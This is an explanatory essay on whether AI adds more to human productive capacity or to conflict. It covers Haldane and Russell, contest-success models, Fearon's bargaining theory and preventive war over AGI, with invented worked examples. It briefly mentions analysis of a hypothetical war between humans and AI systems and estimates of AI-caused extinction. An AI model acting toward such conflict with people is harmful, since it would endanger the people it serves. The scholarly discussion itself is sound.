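# Whether artificial intelligence strengthens humanity's capacity to build civilisation or its capacity for conflict and harm

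## The question and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading, writing, recognising images, planning and writing software. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, treat it as a probable general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to other inventions and has a lot of room for improvement. Steam and electricity, the usual examples, changed both what people could make and how they fought. Clarke and Whittlestone think AI's effects could be very large and long-lasting, but do not claim to know whether those effects will be good or bad for humanity.

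AI adds to both what people can build and what they can destroy, and it arrives in societies that still compete with, threaten and distrust one another. Most of the disagreement is about which addition is larger.

### Two capacities, one skill

Productive capacity is the ability to make, discover, repair and cooperate. Conflict capacity is the ability to seize, coerce, deceive or destroy, or to guard against others who would. Guarding belongs under conflict, even though it isn't wrong, because it produces nothing itself and is needed only when others pose a threat, as a granary needs a watchman only if there are thieves.

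The same skill often strengthens both the capacity to build and the capacity to harm. For example, software that looks for flaws in code might discover that a program never checks the length of the messages it receives, so a message that is too long overwrites neighbouring parts of the computer's memory. The program's owner can use this discovery to add a length check, so that long messages no longer crash the program. An intruder can use it to write a long message that puts his own instructions into that memory, and the computer may then run them. Both start from the same finding, and the outcome depends on who acts on it first and what they do.

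The example also shows how hard it is to separate productive spending from spending on conflict. A repair that stops a hospital's records system from crashing is productive under any circumstances. But if the hospital pays for the repair only because it fears extortion, part of the cost counts as spending on conflict.

### Rivalry without a referee

Each government sees to its own safety because it has no equivalent of the police to turn to. The United Nations can condemn an invasion, but it commands no force that could stop a great power's army.

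This gives rise to the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950 for situations in which one side's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Suppose a state with no plans to attack anyone buys missiles to protect its border. Its neighbour can count the missiles but can't be sure what they are for, or what the next government will intend. The neighbour prudently buys missiles too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money and neither is safer, though each acted reasonably. Robert Jervis, who developed the theory in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when offensive weapons look like defensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending (the offence-defence balance). AI probably meets the first condition, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the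 machines inside are modelling proteins or planning an air campaign.

The Second World War is the standard example of a war that did not start this way, since Nazi Germany was not a frightened state that its neighbours had misread. The traditional remedy against such an opponent is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening losses greater than the attacker's gain. But a threat that restrains a greedy government may alarm a fearful one, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

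Clarke and Whittlestone list several ways in which AI could weaken deterrence between nuclear powers. It could help one side find previously secure launch sites, disable the other side's command systems through a cyber attack, or hide where an attack came from. They list about as many ways AI could aid cooperation, such as machine translation between countries, schemes that reward the truthful sharing of information, and better languages for writing binding commitments such as a disarmament contract. These are all possibilities drawn from the literature of 2022 and earlier, and the number on each side doesn't show whether AI would do more to weaken deterrence or to aid cooperation.

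Rivalry also drives the companies that build AI. In Common Dreams' *Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?*, David Korten writes that executives and national leaders both justify haste by saying that if they do not do it, their competitors will. Hagens's *Ending the AI Arms Race* introduces an interview in which Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, describes a race to the bottom among firms that compete for users' attention. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for cooperation between laboratories and between countries to "pace" the frontier, which makes sense only if he thinks one firm would have trouble slowing down alone.

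Competition between firms is only partly like rivalry between states. It also lowers prices and speeds up the development of useful products, and losing a customer is less serious than losing a city. Firms, unlike states, also have an authority above them. But a regulator's power generally stops at the border, and a government that regards its AI companies as strategic assets has a reason not to use that power.

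### Haldane and Russell

People were arguing about this well before there were computers. On 4 February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a discussion society at Cambridge. *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924), the published version, opens with his memory of a battle in 1915, in which smoke fills the view and the few human figures look like servants of the explosions. He then asks whether anyone could stop scientific research. He thinks a sufficiently universal protest could, but he does not expect one, because capitalists protect scientists for profit and competing nations will not give up the advantage that research gives them.

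Haldane expected physics and chemistry to bring people closer together and "to increase indefinitely man's powers for good and evil". Most of his forecasts were of productive uses of science. He foresaw windmills that store their energy as liquid hydrogen, cheap light, sugar made from plant fibre, and children grown outside the womb. But in his imaginary history of the twentieth century, a productive invention also causes harm. A biologist creates an alga that takes nitrogen from the air and doubles the wheat yield wherever nitrogen was scarce. Food prices collapse, farming countries go bankrupt, and their ruin helps to cause "the disastrous events of 1943 and 1944", although nobody in the story has built a weapon.

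Haldane's hope rests on the argument that applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them, and ordinary people then do what prophets and poets had failed to persuade them to do. His main example was war. Idealists had urged the unity of mankind for centuries without result. Then chemists and the pioneers of flight made war so destructive that governments had to form the nucleus of an international authority, the League of Nations. He thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convince the majority. He admitted a fair chance that such a war would delay world organisation by a couple of thousand years, which he called negligible to a student of geology. He was hopeful only on the condition that mankind adjusted its morality to its powers.

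The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied within the year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). He says he would like to agree, but long experience of statesmen has made him sceptical, and he fears science will serve "the power of dominant groups". He compares humans to dogs, which inherited from wolves a fierce hunger suited to scarce food and so overeat when food is plentiful. He argues that science has likewise let humans overindulge their appetite for power and rivalry, which they do by fighting.

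Russell then describes how people used the higher productivity of industry, first to raise larger families, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more energy into war. Workers no longer needed to produce food and clothing moved into armies, munitions works, diplomatic services, patriotic schooling and the press, as did many scientists. Meanwhile, the railway and the telegraph let a central office command people at a distance, so groups became larger and more obedient, though nearly always within one nation. Russell did not think self-interest would carry organisation across borders. He thought big businesses behaved like two football teams, which could score far more goals by taking turns at open nets, but nobody suggests this because the teams play to win.

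Russell doubts that science could supply the missing goodwill. He imagines physiologists discovering an injection that makes rulers kind, but says that unless the physiologists were already kind, they would rather earn titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with ferocity. The only solid hope he finds is that one power, perhaps the United States, will dominate the world by force and grow milder once it feels secure. He closes by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable to this.

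Haldane and Russell agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both thought science enlarges human power for any purpose, and both thought world government would probably come out of war. They disagreed about what happens to people who hold the new power. Haldane believed they learn from the damage, while Russell believed their passions stay the same and only their means improve. Neither had much evidence beyond one terrible war and a handful of examples, and Russell's account of where the surplus labour went contains no figures. The League, Haldane's best case, failed to prevent the next world war. He had allowed for that, but his argument allows for a delay of two thousand years, which makes it hard to refute and therefore a weak guide to the next twenty.

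### Four answers

A common view today is that AI is neutral and follows its users. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) comes close to this view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he worries less about AI destroying humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. But he does not call AI neutral, and part of his confidence depends on AI favouring humanity. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten mankind to be intelligent enough to value it, and if that fails, he expects other powerful systems to be on the human side. Without the first expectation, what remains is true but not very informative, because a tool can obey every user equally and still make attack much easier than defence.

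The futurist John M. Smart thinks AI mainly strengthens humanity's capacity to build. He argued in January 2026 that people have evolved together with their tools since the first worked stone. He distinguishes evolution, which is creative and unpredictable, from development, which grows "more stable and self-regulating" as new layers of a network form. If he is right, the dangers of AI should shrink as the technology matures. But his claim is about the general direction of complex systems, and it could be true even if a century along the way went very badly. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a more concrete case for hope, that AI could cure most diseases and speed up basic physics and biology.

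Common Dreams' *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster* presents the view that AI mainly harms, stating bluntly that "AI is a military tool." It infers AI's purpose largely from its origins. Computing developed alongside the design of nuclear weapons, military agencies paid for much of the research, armies still fund it heavily, and governments use it to surveil their own citizens. This history explains why military uses came early and attract money, but it supports the conclusion less strongly than the piece suggests. By the piece's own account, the internet also has military origins, yet much of what people do with it has nothing to do with war.

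The fourth answer is that AI amplifies whatever institutions already reward. In *AI and Ecocivilization*, Jeremy Lent (2026) argues that a new technology has many possible uses, and that capitalism develops the ones that serve the dominant economic forces. An entrepreneur with a good idea needs investors, and investors want a large profit. Success then increases the pressure to make money quickly and stay ahead of competitors, so good intentions do not last long. Lent calls this Windigo's Law, after a mythical monster whose hunger grows as it eats.

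Lent applies the same reasoning to the hope that AI will rescue the climate. He relies on Jevons' paradox, the observation that when a process needs less of a resource, people may use the process so much more that they consume more of the resource overall. From this he concludes that AI will worsen inequality and ecological damage, whatever else it can do.

His answer has different policy implications from Franzen's. If users decide the outcome, it makes sense to stop bad users, but if institutions decide it, replacing every bad user with a good one changes little because the same rewards will influence the newcomers. In *We need not focus so much on AI technology* (2026), Marina Gorbis, who directs the Institute for the Future, likewise puts the political, cultural and regulatory systems around AI ahead of the technology.

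Lent's version is weakest in its use of the word "inevitably". A firm can profit from a cure or a repaired program as well as from extraction, so a system that rewards profit will amplify some building too. Lent needs the further premise that extraction is nearly always more profitable, and Jevons' paradox supports that only for the use of materials. His argument about capital also has little bearing on armies, which do not sell their services for a return. The weaker claim that rewards steer development looks sound to critics and defenders of markets alike. Russell had reached a similar position a century earlier, though he emphasised rivalry between nations rather than capital's pursuit of profit.

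### Three tests that can disagree

Some of these people could be right at the same time, since "which addition is larger" can refer to three different measures. The first is total welfare, or whether people on the whole live better after subtracting the harms. The second is the conflict share, the fraction of labour, money and computing that goes into seizing things and guarding them. The third is the worst case, measured by the probability of mass death or state collapse, above all through nuclear war. Amodei's cures concern total welfare, and Russell's complaint about munitions workers concerns the conflict share.

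An invented example shows how far the three measures can diverge. Suppose a society produces 100 units a year and spends 10 on conflict, which leaves 90 to live on. AI doubles its output to 200, but its rivals gain too, everyone arms, and conflict now takes 50. People live on 150, two thirds more than before, although the share spent on conflict has risen from 10% to 25%. If the yearly chance of a war that ends the society also rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the chance of such a war over fifty years rises from about 5% to about 22%.

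Welfare and risk can be combined by multiplying each year's 90 or 150 by the chance that the society still exists. Which society does better then depends on how far ahead one looks, so two people who accept every number here can still disagree about whether AI was worth having. In year 50 the society with AI is ahead, with an expected 117 units against 86. After about 127 years the society without AI has the higher expected welfare each year. Added up over the whole future, with the odds held fixed, the society without AI can expect 90,000 units against 30,000.

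The tests can also diverge in the other direction. Nuclear warheads cost less than mass armies, so a government that relies on them may spend a smaller share of its resources on conflict but face a more destructive worst case.

Evidence on total welfare includes controlled trials of uplift (how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before) and records of output, health and scientific results. The trials are good at isolating what AI contributed, but they tend to be short and seldom count harm to people outside the trial.

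Budgets and the allocation of research staff and computing are evidence of the conflict share, and formal models of production and fighting help to predict when it should rise. The underlying concern, according to Clarke and Whittlestone, is that without coordination each actor must divert some of its resources to military and economic competitiveness or lose out to those who do. Their category is wider than conflict because it includes ordinary business competition. The conflict share is hard to measure in any case, because the flaw-finding software would appear in the accounts as a single purchase.

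The worst case is the hardest to study because a full nuclear war has never happened, so its frequency can't be measured. The available evidence is indirect. It consists of models of why bargaining fails, experiments that put AI models into simulated crises, the history of wars and of agreements between rivals, and expert judgement. Judgements can differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen reports this estimate and explains why he does not share the fear. There are no past cases that could show which of them is closer to the truth.

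## Models of production and fighting

Russell thought industrial societies had put much of their new strength into war, but he offered no way to work out how much they would put there or what might change it. Economists later built models for this. The best known come from Jack Hirshleifer, an American economist who complained that his profession studied how people prosper by making and trading things but neglected how they prosper by taking them. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* compares these to two ways of winning a race, running faster or tripping a rival. Production and trade increase total wealth, while fighting only redistributes it, minus whatever the struggle wastes.

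Fighting has a broad meaning in this literature. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) defines conflict as any situation in which people spend resources against one another, which includes lawsuits as well as wars.

### The contest success function

Suppose two sides each divide a fixed stock of resources, such as labour, between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and a contest success function turns their fighting efforts into shares of that pool:

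p1 = f1^m / (f1^m + f2^m)

Here f1 and f2 are the amounts of effort that side 1 and side 2 put into fighting, and p1 is side 1's share of the pool. Side 2 gets the rest. The exponent m, called decisiveness, is a positive number that sets how much a lead in fighting effort increases a side's share. If side 1 puts in twice the effort of side 2, it gets 59% of the pool when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, 89% when m is 3 and 94% when m is 4. Equal efforts give equal shares at any value of m.

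One can also read p1 as side 1's chance of winning the whole pool. The two readings give the same results if both sides care only about their average winnings.

*Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), describes a derivation that helps explain m. A random factor multiplies each side's effort, and the side with the larger product wins. The less the random factor matters, the higher m is. So m measures how little luck affects a fight, not how powerful the weapons are. One conjecture is that AI could raise m by letting the side with slightly better sensors and software reliably shoot first, where weather and confusion used to offset that advantage.

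### Two equal sides

Suppose each side has R = 100 units of resources, and let A be productivity, the output from one unit of productive effort. The pool is then A × (200 − f1 − f2), and side 1 tries to maximise p1 times the pool.

One more unit of fighting gives side 1 a larger share of a smaller pool. When both sides fight at the same level f, the extra unit raises side 1's share by m/(4f), which is the slope of the function at that point. It also removes A units of output, half of which would have gone to side 1. Side 1 stops adding fighters when the gain equals the loss:

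m/(4f) × A × (200 − 2f) = A/2

A cancels, and f = R·m/(1 + m), which is 100 × m/(1 + m) when R is 100. Each side then has R/(1 + m) left for production. They split the pool evenly, so each consumes A·R/(1 + m).

With A = 1 and m = 1, half of all effort goes into fighting and each side consumes 50. If side 1 raises its fighting to 60 while side 2 stays at 50, side 1's share rises to 54.5%, but the pool shrinks to 90 and it consumes only 49.1. If side 1 instead cuts its fighting to 40, it gets 44.4% of 110, which is 48.9. Neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Both would consume 100 if neither fought, but then either could take the whole pool by putting a small amount of effort into fighting.

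The table adds AI to the example. The numbers are invented, to show how the model works.

| | A | m | Share of effort spent on fighting | Each side consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| AI doubles productivity | 2 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| AI doubles productivity and raises decisiveness to 3 | 2 | 3 | 75% | 50 |
| AI doubles productivity and raises decisiveness to 4 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 40 |

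This model has a stable solution even when m is above 1, a limit many papers assume because some contest models have no stable solution beyond it. As a side adds fighters, each new one raises its share by a smaller percentage and shrinks the pool by a larger percentage, so there is a single best level of fighting at any m. In the third row, for instance, a side that moves from 75 to either 70 or 80 gets about 49.3, less than the 50 it had.

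The break-even rule follows from the formula for consumption. If decisiveness rises from m to m′, both sides are better off only if productivity grows by a factor of more than (1 + m′)/(1 + m). Productivity must more than double if decisiveness rises from 1 to 3, and grow by a factor of more than 2.5 if it rises from 1 to 4. If decisiveness instead fell from 1 to 0.5, each side would consume 67 rather than 50 with no gain in productivity.

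A productivity gain that beats the rule can still come with more fighting. If productivity tripled while m rose to 3, each side would consume 75, which is 50% more than before AI, but fighting would take up three quarters of all effort. AI would have improved total welfare but done harm as measured by the share of effort spent on fighting.

### Gains that cancel

The second row of the table shows that higher productivity alone leaves the share spent on fighting unchanged. Better tools make an hour on the farm worth more but also make the harvest more worth stealing, and in this model the two effects exactly offset each other. Russell expected otherwise because he thought people who have enough comforts turn their spare energy to rivalry. People in the model never have enough, so we can't use it to test whether he was right about real people.

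An equal gain in fighting effectiveness also cancels out. If AI doubles the effect of each unit of fighting effort on both sides, each f in the function becomes 2f, the factor of 2^m cancels from the numerator and denominator, and neither the shares nor the spending change. This roughly applies to two companies that both buy AI legal assistants for a lawsuit against each other. It applies less well to armies, because weapons that are twice as effective usually also destroy more.

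### When one side is poorer

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that the poorer of two rivals often catches up with the richer. The poorer side has less to gain from its own small production than from a share of the common pool, so it puts relatively more into fighting.

Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, with A and m both equal to 1. Each side then spends 50 units on fighting, which is 36% of the rich side's resources and 83% of the poor side's. Because their efforts are equal, they split the pool equally and each consumes 50.

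Hirshleifer adds that the richer side does gain relative to the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough. In the same example with m at 3, the poor side puts everything it has into fighting and the rich side puts in about 73. The rich side takes 64% of the pool, which is still less than the 70% of resources it started with. With m at 4 it takes 71%, slightly more than its starting share, so the paradox no longer holds.

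Hirshleifer considers the long run in two other papers. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) argues that success makes further success easier, so one side will probably come to dominate unless decisiveness is fairly low. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) argues that anarchy, meaning rivalry without a ruler, can last only if decisiveness is low and incomes stay above the minimum people need to survive. If AI raises m a great deal, the arms race in the table may therefore be only a stage before one side dominates.

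### When only one side has AI

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also let the two sides differ in productivity. The more productive side gives up more output for every soldier, so it arms less and wins a smaller share. They think this helps to explain why, for much of history, the highest material rewards went to kings, knights and others who commanded violence.

Skaperdas and Vaidya include a version of the contest success function in which one side has a technological edge in fighting. The table below compares how much a lead in AI would help a side in production and in fighting. Each side starts with 100 units, and only one has AI, which doubles either its productivity or the effectiveness of its fighting.

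| | With m = 1: AI side and rival consume | With m = 3: AI side and rival consume |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 |
| AI doubles one side's productivity | 62 and 88 | 28 and 47 |
| AI doubles one side's fighting effectiveness | 59 and 41 | 31 and 19 |

When the decisiveness of fighting, m, is 1, a government that wants its people to live well should use AI for production, even though its rival gains more than it does. A government that worries mainly about its rival should use it for weapons. Above an m of about 1.4, fighting becomes the better use of AI by either standard, so at an m of 3 both governments would choose it. A rise in m therefore increases the effort that goes into fighting and gives whoever leads in AI a reason to develop the military uses first.

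These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all output can be won or lost by fighting. A country that can keep most of what it makes will also keep most of what AI adds, so it has much less reason to prefer weapons.

### Destruction and bargaining

In the models so far, fighting takes effort but destroys nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add destruction by assuming that only a fraction φ of output survives a war. If both sides expect to fight, this doesn't change how much they arm, because destruction reduces the gain from an extra soldier and the output given up for one in the same proportion. But it gives them a reason to settle, since a settlement saves the output that war would destroy.

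How much the two sides arm in the meantime depends on how they bargain. If they divide the pool according to their chances of winning a war, they arm as heavily as if they meant to fight. If each side gets what it could expect from a war plus half of what they save by avoiding one, weapons have less effect on the shares, and each side spends R·φm/(1 + φm) on fighting. When m is 1 and half of output would survive a war, each side spends 33 units on fighting instead of 50 and consumes 67.

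In that formula, only the product of φ and m affects arming. Suppose AI doubled decisiveness from 1 to 2 and also made war so destructive that 40% of output survived instead of 80%. The greater destructiveness would offset the greater decisiveness, so each side would still spend 44 units on arms, and any gain in productivity would reach consumers in full as long as peace held. But if a war started anyway, through error or a failure to agree, it would destroy 60% of output instead of 20%.

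Garfinkel and Skaperdas also cite work comparing other ways of dividing the pool. It finds that people arm less when the division depends less on what each side could get by fighting. Customs against making threats can therefore save resources even without a court to enforce them.

### Repeated dealings, trade and law

A large literature going back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod shows how cooperation can survive in repeated games, because people who will meet again have a reason to behave well. Garfinkel and Skaperdas accept this but find that the prospect of future rivalry can also encourage war. In their two-period model, the rivals contest a fixed resource, can't sign binding agreements about future arms, and know that the loser of a war will drop out, leaving the winner to enjoy the second period without arming. If both periods matter equally and m is 1, each side prefers war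 to a settlement whenever more than 80% of the resource would survive the fighting. If m is 0.5, the threshold is 89%. Greater decisiveness (a higher m) therefore makes both sides willing to fight more destructive wars. Unlike preventive war, this doesn't require one side to be gaining on the other.

Trade also has mixed effects. Hirshleifer's fuller model, as restated by Heley (2022), adds a parameter for how well the two sides' work fits together, which rises as they trade more. When the sides are equal, raising this parameter has exactly the same effect as raising A, so the pool grows and the share spent on fighting stays the same. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that when countries can trade a resource they are also fighting over, they may arm more heavily, and the extra arms can cost more than the trade brings in.

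Law has the most direct effect, because it protects output from being fought over. Suppose courts or treaties guarantee each side half of what it produces, and only the rest goes into the pool. With A and m at 1, each side would then spend 25 on fighting instead of 50 and consume 75. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that old-fashioned hierarchies reduced fighting among subjects but shifted it to their rulers. Skaperdas and Vaidya credit the modern state, with its laws, checks and balances and bureaucracies, with doing better inside its borders.

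Peace is harder to enforce between states than within them. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) find that two rivals could remain at peace without arming or outside enforcement, but that this is far from certain. It depends on how destructive war would be, how secure output is and how evenly resources are divided between the two sides at the start. AI could affect all three conditions.

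### Experiments with people

The model assumes that people calculate well and care only about their own winnings. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play the game. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people, some of whom faced the same opponent throughout while others changed opponents every round. Their choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, but leaned somewhat towards cooperation, more so with a fixed opponent and in the later rounds. Durham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were learning to trust each other.

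*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) changed the game in two ways. If both players spent nothing on conflict, there was no contest and they kept what they had. Otherwise, the winner chose how much of the loser's output to take. The model predicts that each player will spend half his endowment on conflict and that winners will take everything.

The 76 players faced a new opponent in each of ten rounds and the same opponent in ten others. Against strangers they spent 63% on average, although a player who cares only about money never gains by spending more than 50%. Their average rose from 52% in the first round, close to the prediction, to 72% in the tenth. It rose because players who had been outspent spent much more in the next round, while those who had outspent their opponents did not cut back. Winners took 98% of what they could. The escalation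 suggests that the model underestimates conflict, at least between rivals who don't expect to meet again.

Average spending on conflict fell to 38% when players kept the same opponent, but pairs differed widely. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round and spent 55% on conflict. The other 13 found peace early and spent nothing on conflict from the fourth round until the last, when there were no future rounds to protect. Five of these pairs were peaceful from the start. In the other eight, peace always came after a round in which one player had disarmed completely, leaving himself open to robbery. Peace followed 44% of the time if the winner took relatively little, and 6% of the time if he took a lot. This is encouraging when only small sums are at stake, but a government that disarms even briefly may not get a second chance.

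Unequal strength may make agreement harder, which is relevant if only one side has AI. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reports bargaining experiments in which players who made their own demands fought more often when one was much stronger than the other. When a mediator made the proposal instead, the balance of power did not affect how often they fought.

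### What one would have to measure

Experiments like these test how people respond to a given level of decisiveness. *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017), for example, compared a game in which spending more raised a player's chance of winning with one in which the bigger spender always won. Such experiments can't show how decisive conflict is outside the laboratory, because the experimenter chooses the level.

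Measuring AI's effect on A requires comparing what the same labour and equipment produce with and without AI. Workplace trials make this comparison for single tasks, but the model needs a figure for whole economies.

Decisiveness, m, is harder to measure. According to the contest success function, side 1's odds of winning, p1/p2, equal the ratio of its fighting effort to side 2's, raised to the power m. A researcher could therefore estimate m by recording each side's effort and the winner in many contests, then checking how quickly the odds improve as that ratio grows. If sides with twice the effort win two thirds of the time, m is 1, and if they win eight times out of nine, m is 3. Estimating the effect of AI would require one set of contests from before its use and another from after.

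Contest success functions are hard to estimate from wars. Wars are few, governments hide what they spend, and a side that expects to lose badly often gives in before any fighting starts, so many of the most lopsided contests never appear in the record. A country may also win because of its mountains but appear to have won because of a small lead in arms. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function for conflict and left the task to future research. Twenty years later, Skaperdas and Vaidya set m to 1 for most of their analysis, which they say is for simplicity.

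Computer security might allow a narrower estimate. The organisers of an exercise could set AI systems to attack and defend the same network, vary the computing power on each side and count the break-ins. That would give a value of m for one kind of contest, though m could be quite different for a war between armies.

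## Models of bargaining, shifting power and war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued that a destructive war gives both sides a reason to settle. If so, it is puzzling that wars happen at all. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and much of the debate on whether AI will cause wars starts from his answers.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 10 units, and a war for all of it would cost each of them 1 unit. If the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to it and 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 7 and 9 units is therefore better than war for both. The width of that range, 2 units, equals the combined cost of the war.

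Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. He also considered prizes that can't be split, such as a holy site, but thought they mattered less because states can usually trade on other issues or draw lots.

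### Hidden strength

In the example, suppose the weaker state thinks its opponent has only a 50% chance of winning. It then expects 4 units from a war and will concede at most 6, but the stronger state won't accept less than 7, so no agreement is possible. With these costs, the two sides can't settle if they are so optimistic about their own chances that their estimates of the odds differ by more than 20 percentage points.

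The stronger state can't prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak state would make the same announcement. It could demonstrate a new weapon, but that might help the enemy find a defence.

Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD (2025), thinks AI makes it even harder for states to judge a rival's strength. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he points out that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not how capable its AI is. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models for internal use. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a possible war between people and AI systems. Two of his concerns also apply to wars between states: AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has seen how new kinds of weapons perform in a real war.

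AI could also reduce uncertainty by helping governments process more information about their rivals. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics and neglects such bargaining advantages. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes a similar view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she says she thinks AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, and that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before it arrives.

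More information won't always help, though. Delaney notes that if a country learns its rival's AI is better than the country had thought, it might become more frightened.

Bad information is a separate danger. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war", but a single account is weak evidence of how close it came.

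AI could also make wars more likely by lowering their cost. If robots replaced soldiers and cut each side's cost from 1 unit to 0.2, the range of acceptable bargains would shrink from 2 units to 0.4, and a disagreement of 4 percentage points about the odds of winning could prevent a settlement. However, RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says the effect of unmanned systems on leaders' readiness to use lethal force "remains unclear".

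Leaders may also weigh the harm of war differently from their citizens. A comment on the online post *ai takeoff and nuclear war* points out that calling wars rational or irrational treats each state as a single agent. A president who expects to spend the war in a bunker may see little personal risk in it, even when it would ruin the country.

### A preventive war, worked through

The commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose two states share an income of 1 unit in each of ten periods. The winner of a war would take all the remaining income, and fighting would cost each side 1 unit. One state has a 50% chance of winning now, but AI is about to make its rival stronger. For the declining state, fighting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units.

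The rising state can offer concessions to avoid war, but in the first period it can give at most that period's whole income, 1 unit. After that it holds the bargaining power, so it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting later, which is 9p′ − 1, where p′ is the declining state's later chance of winning. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (9p′ − 1) = 9p′ to the declining state.

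If p′ is 0.45, waiting is worth up to 4.05 and peace holds. If p′ is 0.2, waiting is worth only 1.8, so the declining state attacks. This is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In this example, the state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 50% to below about 44%.

War leaves both states worse off than a deal could. The rising state could promise the other slightly more than a third of the income in each later period. Waiting would then be worth more than 4 to the other state, and the rising state would still get almost 6, compared with the 4 it expects from war. But once the rising state is stronger, it can keep the peace by paying 0.8 in total instead of 3. It would gain 2.2 by breaking its promise, so the promise is believable only if the rising state would lose more than 2.2 as a result of breaking it.

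The outcome also depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%, then to 39%, 31% and 20% in successive periods. The rising state can now prevent war at each step, but only by giving up about 95% of the income in each of those four periods. A large shift can be peaceful if it is slow enough for the rising state to compensate the declining state in each period.

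States also avoid war if it costs enough. If it costs each side less than 4, the break-even point stays at about 44%. If it costs more, the declining state is better off waiting, even if it is certain to lose a later war, because it still collects the first period's income.

| Change in the declining state's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Fighting now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Result |
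|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% at once | 1 | 4 | 4.05 | Peace |
| 50% to 20% at once | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | War |
| 50% to 20% over four periods | 1 | 4 | 4.05 | Peace |
| 50% to 20% at once | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

### Would AI shift power that far?

Delaney expects the first country to develop superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. He puts the chance of this above 50% if one country gets there alone. No treaty could then restrain that country, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it for breaking one. Its rivals might therefore have a self-interested case for attacking first, even though they would gladly accept a guaranteed share of the wealth that superintelligence could bring.

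The fear of domination also makes the costs of war a weaker deterrent. In the example, the worst outcome for the declining state is to receive nothing in later periods. Suppose that defeat would also end its independence, which it counts as a further loss of 5. If waiting makes this loss certain and fighting now makes it only 50% likely, attacking is worthwhile until the cost of war to the attacker reaches 6.5, up from 4 in the original example.

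Delaney gives no figure for the chance of such a war, but says he now thinks it more likely than he did before. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three scenarios and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than a war to prevent one. The attacker would then be the leader, not the laggard as usually pictured. The only state with AGI is also a declining power, because its advantage will shrink when a rival catches up.

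Fearon is less worried about AI than Delaney's use of his theory might suggest. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that people overstate the military advantage of getting AGI first, because nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A state that leads in AI might become far richer than its nuclear-armed rivals and still not dare to invade them.

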